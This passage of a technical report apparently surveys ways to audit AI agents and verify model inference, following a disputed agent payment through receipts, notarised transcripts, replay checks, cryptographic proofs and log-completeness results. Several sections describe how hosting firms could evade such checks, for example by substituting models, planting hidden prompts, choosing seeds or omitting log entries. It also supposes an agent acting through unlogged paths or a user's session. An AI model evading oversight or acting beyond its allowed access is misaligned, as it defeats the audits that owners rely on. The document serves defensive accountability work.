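No service issued Sello receipts when Figuera wrote in May 2026, and he acknowledges that none had a reason to. The software is at an early stage. The June release of the Sello package for Python lets a service issue receipts, but its example uses a log on the developer's own machine. Figuera thinks adoption could come through a legal duty, payment systems that settle only when a service issues a receipt, or customers who pay more for services that issue them.

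Payment systems have gone furthest in issuing receipts, although what those receipts can prove varies. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires the merchant to sign the proposed purchase and the payment processor to then return a signed receipt to the agent and to the company that supplied the payment credentials. That company's copy is useful in a dispute because the hosting firm cannot delete it. However, the specification does not cover how long anyone must keep the receipts or how the buyer can obtain them.

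x402 is a protocol for charging for individual web requests. Sellers can switch on an extension, documented in x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, that signs the price offered and a receipt after payment. The receipt names the payer, the web address and the time, but not the amount or what the seller delivered. To establish the price, an auditor also needs the matching offer. The seller sends both documents to the software that paid, so the hosting firm could throw them away. The Machine Payments Protocol requires even less. The receipt in MPP's *Receipts* is optional and has no signature field, but it includes a reference that an auditor can look up in the payment network's records.

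The party that loses money in a dispute has the clearest reason to keep evidence. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* reports that the merchant will usually bear the loss when an American consumer disputes an agent's credit-card purchase. It also reports that Visa requires the platforms behind such purchases to preserve records. On 25 November Shopify began giving merchants more evidence for contesting chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). But a merchant has little reason to preserve evidence that helps the customer. For example, it would readily keep proof of delivery but might not keep a cheaper offer that it later withdrew.

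A bank's receipt also does not show whether the agent had authority to pay. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

### When the log returns only some of the receipts

An inclusion proof shows that a particular receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every receipt matching the buyer's search. If the bank issued 20 receipts under the buyer's token and the log returned only 10, all 10 would pass every check and the buyer would have no sign that the others existed.

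The log's operator may withhold receipts, but a search can also miss them without anyone being dishonest, because the index is incomplete or the buyer searched the wrong log. Figuera states that Sello's first version helps an owner find receipts but does not prove that the owner has found them all. He proposes three remedies.

The log could sign a statement that its answer contains every matching receipt up to a given log size. If a missing receipt turned up later, the signed statement would be evidence that the answer was false. Until then, the buyer would have to trust the operator. An index that outsiders can verify would give stronger assurance. Sigstore plans to build one for Rekor, but the new Rekor currently has no search index.

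The buyer could instead download the whole log and search it independently. This protects against a dishonest search service but may involve a lot of data. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 receipts a day, each owner would have to download 4.7 gigabytes a day to find their own half-megabyte of receipts.

The third option is for the bank to send each receipt to several independent logs and for the buyer to search them all. With three logs, all three would have to withhold a receipt to hide it. This is probably the easiest remedy to adopt because the token can already list several logs, but it depends on the bank submitting each receipt to all of them.

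### Evidence without the service's cooperation

If the bank and the model company refuse to issue receipts, the hosting firm could save its encrypted exchanges with them, but such a transcript proves nothing by itself. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), by the developers of the open-source notarisation tool TLSNotary, explains that TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections, gives both ends the same secret key for authenticating messages. The hosting firm can therefore forge any reply and authenticate it as the bank would. The bank's certificate proves its identity when the connection opens, but the bank doesn't sign the messages that follow.

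*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having a notary join the connection. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) is a framework for checking an agent's outputs when its operator might replace the model, alter its inputs or invent its answers. It assumes that the outside services behave correctly.

VET starts from an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one. For a model behind an API, the entry gives the model's name, the web address, the notary's public key, and hashes of the code that builds each request and reads each reply. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so the hosting firm cannot replace the listed model or notary without changing that identity.

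The main form of evidence is a Web Proof, which the hosting firm makes with the notary:

1. The harness opens a connection to the model company. The harness and the notary each hold only part of the connection's secret key, and neither can complete the session alone.
2. They use multi-party computation, a method of computing jointly on data that neither party reveals to the other, to encrypt the request and authenticate the reply. Only the harness sees the text.
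3. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. The harness can no longer change the text without breaking the match.
4. The firm shows an auditor the relevant parts and hides others, such as its password for the API.
5. The auditor checks the notary's signature and the server's identity. The auditor then confirms that the request and reply fit the code listed in the identity document, and that the reply contains the disputed output.

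The model company doesn't have to change anything. The notary doesn't see the text, although TLSNotary's *FAQ* notes that it learns the time of the session and the length of the messages.

VET can also use a trusted-hardware proxy. The harness sends its request to a program inside a trusted execution environment. The program forwards the request and signs both the request and the reply. This is much faster than a Web Proof, but the proxy handles the text unencrypted, so anyone who breaks the hardware's protection can read it. Grigor and colleagues recommend the proxy for public data such as price feeds.

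There is a proof that an agent's combined evidence is sound if the evidence for every component is sound. The combination withstands only attackers that every component can withstand. If the purchasing agent's price feed relied on an Intel processor, someone able to extract that processor's keys could forge prices, however good the Web Proofs for the model were.

### What notarisation costs

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay on Google Cloud machines with four virtual processors. They compared direct calls to commercial model APIs with calls through a proxy and through a notary. Each exchange had a fixed size of 500 bytes for the request and one kilobyte for the reply, and the notarised conversations lasted up to 32 messages. These are the mean times per message, in seconds:

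| Model | Direct call | Trusted-hardware proxy | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The paper reports that notarised calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. That holds for the first message with every model, and for the average over a 32-message conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was about 4.2 seconds a message. By the 32nd message, however, notarised calls took more than three times as long with four of the five models, and nearly eight times as long with the smallest.

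Calls slow down as a conversation gets longer because the harness resends all of it with every request, so the notary has to process more data each time. Summarising older messages would limit this growth. The size of the model makes little difference. By contrast, Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per output for a cryptographic proof of a network with only 61,000 parameters.

The first design kept one connection open for the whole conversation. Setup took 9.8 seconds for a maximum of six messages. The improved design opens a new connection for every message and prepares the next one while the current one is in use. This cut the initial setup to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages.

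If each of the purchasing agent's 1,000 daily actions needed one notarised call to Claude Haiku 4.5, the extra delay would total about 40 minutes a day, based on the average measured over 32 messages. That is tolerable for purchases but would be a problem for an agent that has to respond within a second.

Grigor and colleagues also built VeriTrade, an agent that trades on CoW Swap, a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange. It gets prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through a trusted-hardware proxy, since that information is public. Claude Haiku 4.5 chooses the trades, and Web Proofs cover the calls to the model because they contain a secret API key and may contain private instructions. Over 20 runs of each method, a verified decision took 5.8 seconds on average with a Web Proof and 4.2 seconds with a proxy. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters for an agent that trades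 only periodically.

VeriTrade publishes its evidence with each trade, so anyone can check that the listed model made the decision from the listed data. The demonstration shows that VET works with real services. It doesn't test whether an operator could mislead investors by running the agent repeatedly and publishing only favourable decisions.

In *TessPay* (2026), a service agent is paid from escrow only after TLSNotary has verified the delegation of the task, the model's answer and the tool call. This gives the operator a direct financial reason to produce the evidence, which is the link between settlement and proof that Figuera hopes for.

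### Trust in the notary

If the hosting firm also ran the notary, it could invent a conversation and sign it. TLSNotary's developers stress that nobody outside a session can rule out such collusion from the proof alone, so anyone who checks the signature later has to trust the notary.

The buyer could act as notary for its own agent. It would then know that there had been no collusion, but its software would have to be online for every notarised call. The bank or a court would also have less reason to believe the result, since the buyer is a party to the dispute. A notary chosen jointly by the buyer and the hosting firm would be more persuasive.

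Grigor and colleagues argue that a notary requires less trust than secure hardware does. This is right about secrecy, because the notary never sees the text, but less convincing about forgery, because a notary that colludes with the firm, or anyone who steals the notary's key, can authenticate a conversation that never happened. Running the notary inside a trusted execution environment makes it harder to subvert, but brings back the dependence on the chip maker. It also added about 12% to the time of a 32-message session.

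TLSNotary also suggests requiring signed statements from several independent notaries. Each notary has to join a separate connection, so the method suits requests that the agent can safely repeat. The purchasing agent could check the status of the 4,800-euro payment through three notaries, but it should not send the payment instruction three times. Splitting one notary's job among several organisations would avoid the repetition. Grigor and colleagues list this as an option, but TLSNotary's developers wrote in June 2026 that it was not yet practical.

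VET does not yet guarantee that a proof is recent. The hosting firm could present, as the basis for Monday's payment, a genuine proof from last week in which the model proposed paying the same supplier 4,800 euros. Grigor and colleagues propose adding timestamps or public random values. A unique order number in each request would also let the auditor tell the two payments apart.

### The disputed payment

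For the 4,800-euro payment, the two methods would produce different evidence:

| What the auditor wants to know | Sello receipts | VET proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bank receive this instruction? | Yes, if the bank issues receipts | Yes, if the firm notarised its connection to the bank |
| Did the model propose the payment? | The bank's receipt cannot show this | Yes, if the firm notarised the call to the model |
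| Had the supplier made a cheaper offer? | The supplier's receipt holds a hash of its reply, which the auditor can compare with a copy | The proof can show the reply itself |
| Did the buyer approve the payment? | Only if a separate approval service issued a receipt | Only if the approval came from a service whose reply the firm notarised |
| Who could withhold the evidence? | The service or the log | The hosting firm |

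The buyer's approval is the hardest thing to prove. A Web Proof may show that the request to the model contained the words "buyer approved", but the harness could have written them. The proof would then be a genuine record of the model acting on a false statement. If approvals came through a separate service that the buyer controlled, that service could sign them, and the auditor could look for a signed approval that matched the payment.

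The methods are most useful together. Suppose a receipt shows that the bank received the instruction, but the hosting firm doesn't produce a proof that the model proposed it. The firm may have sent the instruction itself, or it may be hiding a proof that would damage its case. The auditor cannot tell which, but if the contract required the firm to produce a proof for every payment, the firm has broken the contract either way.

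## Checking a recorded run by running it again

Receipts and notarised transcripts both need an outside party to take part while the agent is working. An auditor who arrives after the run with only the log and a copy of the software can still feed the recorded inputs to that software and compare the results with the recorded outputs. For example, if the log records that the model read a supplier's offer and proposed paying 4,800 euros, the auditor can give the same model the same offer and check whether it proposes the same amount.

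### PeerReview

The classic design for this kind of audit comes from Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*. It serves networks of machines whose owners do not trust one another. Each machine keeps its own log and has several other machines as witnesses. These witnesses read the log's entries and re-run them, whereas the witnesses of a transparency log only sign its heads. If the hosting firm and the supplier both used PeerReview, a message from the purchasing agent would go through these steps:

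1. The hosting firm's server logs the message and sends it with a signature over the entry's number and the log's latest hash.
2. The supplier's server checks the signature, logs the message and returns an acknowledgement that commits to its own log in the same way.
3. The supplier's server forwards the firm's signature to the firm's witnesses.
4. Each witness periodically asks the firm for every entry between the oldest and newest signatures it holds. The entries must form one hash chain that matches all the signatures in between, which is impossible if the firm keeps two versions of its log.
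5. The witness starts a reference copy of the firm's program from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs, and compares its outputs with the logged ones.

The program has to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Any difference in the last step then proves that the firm's server departed from the program. The evidence is the log entries and the firm's signature, so anyone who gets it from a witness can replay the run without trusting the witness. A dishonest witness can't frame the firm, because it can't forge that signature.

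A server that stops answering leaves no such evidence, because other machines cannot distinguish a message lost by the network from a refusal to answer. PeerReview therefore marks the server as "suspected" and reserves "exposed" for proven faults. Other machines can stop dealing with a suspected server, and the suspicion ends when it answers. In the buyer's case, a contract could set a deadline after which failure to answer counts as a breach.

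Every faulty machine needs at least one honest witness. In a network of 1,000 machines, a tenth of them faulty, guaranteeing this takes 100 witnesses per machine. Five random witnesses per machine are enough if it is acceptable to have a 1% risk that some machine has only faulty witnesses. The chance that all five are faulty is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, for each machine, which adds up to about 1% across all 1,000.

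*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea to unmodified software by running it inside a virtual machine that records what an auditor needs to replay the run. One example is an online shooting game in which each player's own computer counts that player's ammunition. The other players cannot see whether someone has tampered with the count, but an auditor can find out by replaying the record from that player's computer.

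The purchasing agent's harness is an ordinary program and much easier to replay than the model. An auditor could replay it in the same way if the log held all its inputs, including the model's answers and the time. Suppose the approved harness asks the buyer before any payment above 2,000 euros. Given the model's logged proposal to pay 4,800 euros, the replayed harness would stop and ask. If the log shows a payment with no request to the buyer, the server did not run that harness as written.

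### Why a model's answers vary

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score called a logit. The software then usually picks at random among the high-scoring tokens. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the harness can make this step repeatable by logging the seed.

Rounding causes more trouble, because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order on a graphics processor depends on the type of processor, the software, and how many other users' requests it handles in the same batch. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and everything after it may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter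 and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even with random sampling switched off.

An operator can remove this variation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens in the usual way, replays them in batches of a fixed shape, and rolls back if the results differ. *EigenAI* (2026) aims for bit-identical outputs, so that a simple comparison can settle a dispute. But exact matching generally requires the operator and the checker to use the same software and type of processor.

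Tools present a different problem because their answers can change. The price feed may return a different price within a minute, so the auditor has to use the logged answer instead of calling the feed again. PeerReview has the same limit. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, and a replay would accept the report as a genuine input. A receipt or Web Proof from the price feed would give the auditor a better reason to believe the logged price.

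### Re-running with a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR, which accepts small differences between runs. The checker feeds the whole recorded text through the model at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. For each token `c` in the log, the checker computes

`gap = max_i (l_i + T × g_i) - (l_c + T × g_c)`

Here `l_i` is the checker's logit for token `i`, `g_i` is the random number that the seed assigns to that token, and `T` is the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness. The gap is zero if the checker would have picked the logged token, which happened for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs. *IMMACULATE* (2026) shows that averaging helps because different weights shift the logits systematically, while the same weights leave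 only numerical noise.

The tests used models with up to 30 billion parameters. After about 300 tokens, Token-DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of only the model's working memory. When the honest runs came from several types of hardware, the method could not reliably detect that the largest model was using a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

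An instruction to the bank may be only 50 tokens long, so on its own it would give weak evidence of compression. An average can also hide a single changed token, such as an extra zero in the amount. Karvonen and colleagues found that statistics emphasising rare, large gaps catch such faults better. A failed check is still weaker evidence than a failed replay in PeerReview, because the check fails when a score exceeds a threshold, and a second auditor with different hardware may get a different score.

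### Fingerprints of internal values

The operator can also save part of the model's internal state during the run. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) encodes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer as a 258-byte fingerprint every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. If the purchasing agent writes 500 tokens per action, its fingerprints take up about 4 megabytes a day.

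In TOPLOC, the checker re-runs the model and counts mismatches among 128 values. Honest runs on different processors and software had at most 28 mismatches, and the threshold was 38. Runs with a hidden system prompt added by the operator had at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is small. Karvonen and colleagues instead use random projections of the internal values, and detected 4-bit compression from two tokens.

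A fingerprint shows that the model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. The hosting firm could write the payment instruction itself, run the genuine model over it and save a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR makes this much harder, because the logged tokens also have to match what the model would generate with the seed.

SVIP, an earlier method, trains a small model to turn the large model's internal values into a fingerprint that depends on the client's secret. The client can check the fingerprint without re-running the large model. According to Ong and colleagues, whose method competes with SVIP, it rejects 3% of honest answers and accepts 4.4% of dishonest ones. At 1,000 honest actions a day, that would mean about 30 false alarms daily. SVIP also needs a trusted party to retrain the small model.

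*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that SVIP's client requests the fingerprint after receiving the answer, so a provider can answer users with a cheap model and run the advertised one only for checks. The paper proposes that the provider commit to its fingerprints in a Merkle tree before the checker asks to see any.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

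A zero-knowledge proof lets the checker verify a model's computation without repeating it or seeing the weights. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, then expresses the computation as equations between whole numbers and proves that the equations hold.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work, shows why checking can cost less than computing. To check a claimed product `C = AB`, the checker picks a random vector `r` and tests whether

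`Cr = A(Br)`

This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, which is far less work than multiplying two large matrices. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime `p` of about two billion, a wrong `C` passes with probability at most `1/p`. Full proof systems use related random checks for the rest of the model, and use commitments so that the checker doesn't have to handle the matrices.

The largest demonstration is FlashProve, which Anthropic released with academic and industry collaborators in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. One H100 graphics processor handled about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 19 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed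 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens of context, which is short for an agent, and does not cover random sampling. By default, each proof checks a single output token. The proofs also apply to an integer version of the model. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer version's top choice at every token. A hosting firm that wanted an exact proof of the whole reply would therefore have to run the integer version from the start.

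*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers whole replies, including random sampling, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. The largest models tested have about 32 billion parameters. Proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. If each of the purchasing agent's 1,000 daily actions used that many tokens, each day's proofs would cost $64, occupy the processor for nearly 26 hours and fill 141 gigabytes. Proving only the payments would be more realistic. Sable's proofs can leak information about the weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Its integer version of one model had the same most likely token as the original at only 86% of positions, so a buyer would need to test that version before relying on it.

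### Committees that re-run disputed steps

A committee can run the same model and accept the majority's answer, but a committee of seven has to run it seven times. It takes less computation to accept the operator's result unless someone challenges it, and to re-run only the disputed step if someone does.

Suppose the hosting firm and a challenger agree on the agent's state at the start of the day but not after action 1,000. Both have committed to a hash of the state after every action. A referee compares their hashes after action 500. If the hashes match, the first disagreement came later. If not, it came at or before action 500. The referee keeps halving the range this way, and ten comparisons narrow the dispute to one action, which the referee or a small committee re-runs. The same search can continue inside that action until it reaches a single calculation.

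This works only if at least one honest challenger has the weights and re-runs the agent. The software must also be deterministic, or honest parties could dispute rounding differences. Grigor and colleagues consider these methods generally unsuitable for agents that use a model through an API, partly because outside data changes quickly and the methods offer no natural way to keep parts of the run private.

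The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | Reported errors | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, prompt and seed | One pass over the text | Almost none for 4-bit compression after 300 tokens | 30 billion parameters |
| TOPLOC | Weights, prompt and fingerprints | One pass, plus 8 bytes per token | None in its tests | 70 billion |
| SVIP | A trained checking model and a secret | About 6 milliseconds per check | 3% false alarms, 4.4% missed | 13 billion in Ong and colleagues' comparison |
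| FlashProve | Commitment to the weights, and the proof | About 72 to 94 times the graphics-processor time of ordinary software | Negligible in theory, if the code is correct | 400 billion |
| Sable | Commitment to the weights, and the proof | 41 to 50 times the time of running its integer model | Negligible in theory, if the code is correct | About 32 billion |
| Dispute committee | Weights and deterministic software | About one run if nobody objects, plus any challenger's run | Depends on an honest challenger | Limited by what members can run |

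### Re-running a random sample

An auditor can save money by re-running only some steps. If the auditor re-runs each step with probability `q`, and the firm substituted `s` steps, the chance of re-running at least one of them is

`1 - (1 - q)^s`

With `q = 0.05` and `s = 20`, this is about 64%. Raising it to 95% would require re-running about 14% of the steps. These figures assume that a re-run always reveals a substitution. If it does so 90% of the time, the 64% falls to about 60%.

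Random checks work best against repeated cheating, such as using a cheaper model all day. If the firm tampered only with the 4,800-euro payment, a 5% sample would have a 5% chance of including it, so the auditor should check every large payment and sample the rest. If each re-run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 50 re-runs have about a 40% chance of at least one, so a single failed check should lead to a closer look before anyone alleges fraud.

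The firm must commit to its log before it learns which steps the auditor will check. If a public formula picked the steps from the log head, the firm could change a harmless entry and try again until the sample missed all 20 substitutions, which would take about three attempts on average. The auditor can prevent this by picking steps at random after receiving the head.

Sampling can also speed up the proof of a single answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) commit to all of a model's internal values and open only those on randomly chosen paths. They report that the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds to prove the whole computation with zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system. The sample proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with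 183 kilobytes, and a small alteration outside the chosen paths could go undetected.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs of the floating-point software that providers actually run. If at least half of the computation is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the fault with probability 2^-105. Even a provider that retried 2^64 times would succeed with a probability of only about 2^-41. The weakness is the one-half threshold, because a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would take 691 samples in each of three groups and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

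### What a successful re-run leaves open

Suppose the hosting firm added an instruction to favour one supplier, ran the approved model on the altered prompt, and logged that prompt. A re-run from the log would pass, because the model did produce the recorded output from that prompt. TOPLOC detected hidden prompts only because the checker used the original prompt. The auditor therefore needs to check the logged prompt against another source, such as the buyer's own copy or the hash in Monday's attestation.

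The firm could also choose the seed. If the model picked the more expensive supplier once in 20 runs, the firm could try different seeds until the model picked that supplier, which would take about 20 attempts on average, and log only that run. Every token would still match on replay. Sable derives the seed from a random number that the client supplies, so the firm can't freely choose a favourable one.

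Closed weights are a bigger obstacle. If the purchasing agent uses a closed model through an API, neither the buyer, the hosting firm nor a public committee can re-run it. The model company could give an auditor confidential access, but others would then have to trust that auditor. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) instead looks at the reasoning summaries that hosted models show users for signs that one model has been substituted for another. This requires much less access but does not reproduce the computation.

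Zero-knowledge proofs could let outsiders check a closed model without seeing its weights. But FlashProve's demonstration used a model with public weights, and Ticong reports that Anthropic has not announced plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services. The commitment in such a proof identifies the model's weights but does not show whether the model is safe or competent. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes using these proofs to check whether the model now running is the one that outside evaluators tested. For this check, the evaluators have to publish the commitment for the model they tested so that the buyer can compare it with the one in the proof.

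## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

An auditor can re-run only the steps that a log contains. If the purchasing agent made a payment and its harness wrote no entry, the auditor has no step to replay, and a witness that stores the log head every hour will preserve the incomplete log just as it would a complete one. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals, since it protects only the events that reach it. Zhao proves that no amount of hashing or signing can ensure that a log is complete.

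### One month of email

The proof builds on the firm's claim that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim because it doesn't specify a policy, period or records. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, the firm's authorisation server must hold a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email left. This claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

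The verdict is "contradicted" if the records prove at least one breach, "supported" if they include every email in scope and each one complied, and "undecidable" otherwise. A breach that consists of something missing, such as a permission, can be proved only if the record that should contain the missing item is complete for the period.

Three separate writers supply the evidence on four emails:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server | Mail gateway | Finding |
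|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Names a permission | Approval at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and file | Delivery at 10:02:15, with a matching hash | Complied |
| Second | Only a confirmation from the chat interface | Complete log, no permission | Delivery to an outside address | Breached P-7 |
| Third | Names no permission | Log for that hour lost in a storage migration | Delivery | Undecidable |
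| Fourth | No entry | No permission | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The second email alone contradicts the claim about March. The third email does not establish another breach, because the lost log may have contained a valid permission. Zhao treats the loss as a record-keeping failure and reports it separately.

The fourth email is missing from the agent's signed log, which lists only three and still passes every check. The agent may have sent the extra email by a path that the harness didn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the same account. The gateway recorded the account but not the program that used it, so the auditor knows that the email is missing from the log but not who sent it. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program connected.

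A log entry may also lack the details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues measure separately how many relevant actions appear in a log and how many of the fields needed to reconstruct them are present. If the purchasing agent's harness logged every call to the bank but left out the amounts, the log would score perfectly on the first measure, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had spent 480 euros or 4,800.

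### Two histories, one log

In the model behind Zhao's proof, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. This party writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it leaves behind. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

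Suppose that in one world the purchasing agent made 40 payments and the buyer approved them all. In a second world, it made the same 40 and a 41st that nobody approved, and the harness wrote no entry for the 41st. The two logs are identical, down to the signed head, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both worlds on the claim that the buyer approved every payment. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable" in both. This is an instance of Zhao's lemma that the verdict is undecidable if two worlds leave the same records and the claim holds in only one of them.

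More generally, if any history could gain one more violating action without changing the independent records the auditor reads, the auditor can never soundly support the claim. A verdict of "supported" is wrong if the claim is already false. If the claim is true, adding one hidden violation makes it false without changing the records, so the lemma applies.

Signatures, hash chains and witnessed log heads don't help detect actions missing from the log, because all of them are computed from the entries that the audited party submits. A payment left out of the log changes none of those entries, so it changes no hash or signature. A witness that stored a count of 1,000 entries can show that the log later shrank, but not that the agent took 1,001 actions. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a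 log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. If the only record that the buyer approved 4,800 euros to this supplier comes from the harness, the records could look the same even if the buyer had approved nothing. A complete list of payments from the bank would not show whether the buyer gave approval.

### Why refuting is easier than supporting

Under the same model, one breach is enough to refute a claim. If the bank's statement shows the agent's 4,800-euro payment, and the buyer's approval service has a complete log with no approval for it, then every world that fits these records contains an unapproved payment. The claim is refuted even if the hosting firm has lost the rest of its log.

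To support the claim that the buyer approved every payment, the auditor needs statements for every account the agent could pay from, and a matching approval for each payment on them. If the auditor doesn't know about even one of these accounts, they can't support the claim.

A missing record can turn a refutation into an undecidable verdict, which gives an operator a reason to keep poor records. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records lack the needed evidence. A buyer can settle this in advance with a contract that makes the hosting firm liable for any payment it cannot document.

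### If the assumptions fail

The impossibility result still holds if the audited party can also invent entries, because this only adds possible worlds, and the two used to prove the result are still among them. Refutation becomes weaker, however. The gateway showed only that the second email left from a shared account, and the agent's own log entry tied the email to the agent. If that entry could be invented, the auditor would need the gateway to identify the sender.

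An honest firm is more at risk from errors by the independent writers. If an authorisation server silently lost a valid permission, a lawful email would look like a breach. Collusion, by contrast, can hide a real breach. In the email case, the firm's own IT staff export the gateway's log. If they deleted the fourth delivery, the auditor would again have only a single account of events. The model also depends on the assumption that an approval from a signed-in account came from its holder, which fails if the agent can use that person's session.

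Even an accurate and independent gateway misses emails that bypass it, for example through a webmail account. Zhao's conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. Support also requires something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

### Writing the entry first

Several designs try to make unrecorded actions impossible by writing each log entry before the action it describes. If a harness made a payment first, a crash before it wrote the entry would leave the payment unrecorded. When the entry is written first, a crash can leave the outcome unknown, but the auditor can ask the bank what happened. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime that stores each record before starting the activity that the record authorises, though after a crash someone may still have to reconcile some calls with the outside service.

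Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, define a log as complete "by construction" if no path through the software lets an action take effect before its entry exists. Instructing the agent to log its own actions doesn't meet this definition, because a bug or a dishonest operator could keep an entry out of the log.

The K-Veritas tool signs records of computational experiments and of agents' actions. At the start of a session, an outside server signs the list of action types to be recorded, such as tool calls and file writes. A hook between each agent and its tools then adds an entry to a hash chain before letting each action proceed. The server, which receives only hashes, signs the last link when the session closes. Each entry also names the agent that acted, so nobody can later attribute a payment to a different agent.

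The guarantee covers only what is on that list. If the hook records the command "run this script" but not what the script does, a script that sends 50 emails could appear as a single entry. The hook also relies on the operating system. Keita and Homan acknowledge that their software cannot resist someone who has modified the system's core. The hosting firm could make such a change on its own server.

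*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) clearly shows the difference between enforcing the rule that a decision is recorded before the agent acts and only requesting it. Janus can connect an agent to its tools through a proxy, which stands in front of the tool server and holds each consequential call until a signed record of the decision is safely stored. Alternatively, the agent's own program asks Janus for permission and is expected to wait for the answer. A program that ignored a refusal could still make a payment, and only the payment's own record would reveal it.

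Arslan killed the log-writing process 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no damage to the log's integrity. Recording and checking a step added a median of 5.4 milliseconds when the system was otherwise idle. The log held up well against crashes, but Arslan states that whoever holds the signing key can still write a second log or a consistent false one.

### Who holds the password

Controlling the order works only if the agent has no other way to act. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, derive completeness from control over credentials, the keys and passwords that services accept. For the purchasing agent, their argument would run like this:

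1. Only one component, the effector, holds the credentials for paying from the buyer's account.
2. Before each payment, the effector sends an entry to a recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
3. No other credentials can move the money.
4. Nobody has stolen the recorder's signing key.

Any payment must then pass through the effector, and the effector cannot pay without an acknowledgement, so every payment has an earlier log entry. The argument is sound, but whether the first and third conditions hold depends on how the firm manages its passwords, and cryptography cannot establish that.

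Rhodes and Kang make this explicit in their security bound. The chance that an attacker produces an execution that passes validation but breaks one of their guarantees is at most

`negligible + e_tc + e_dep + e_clock`

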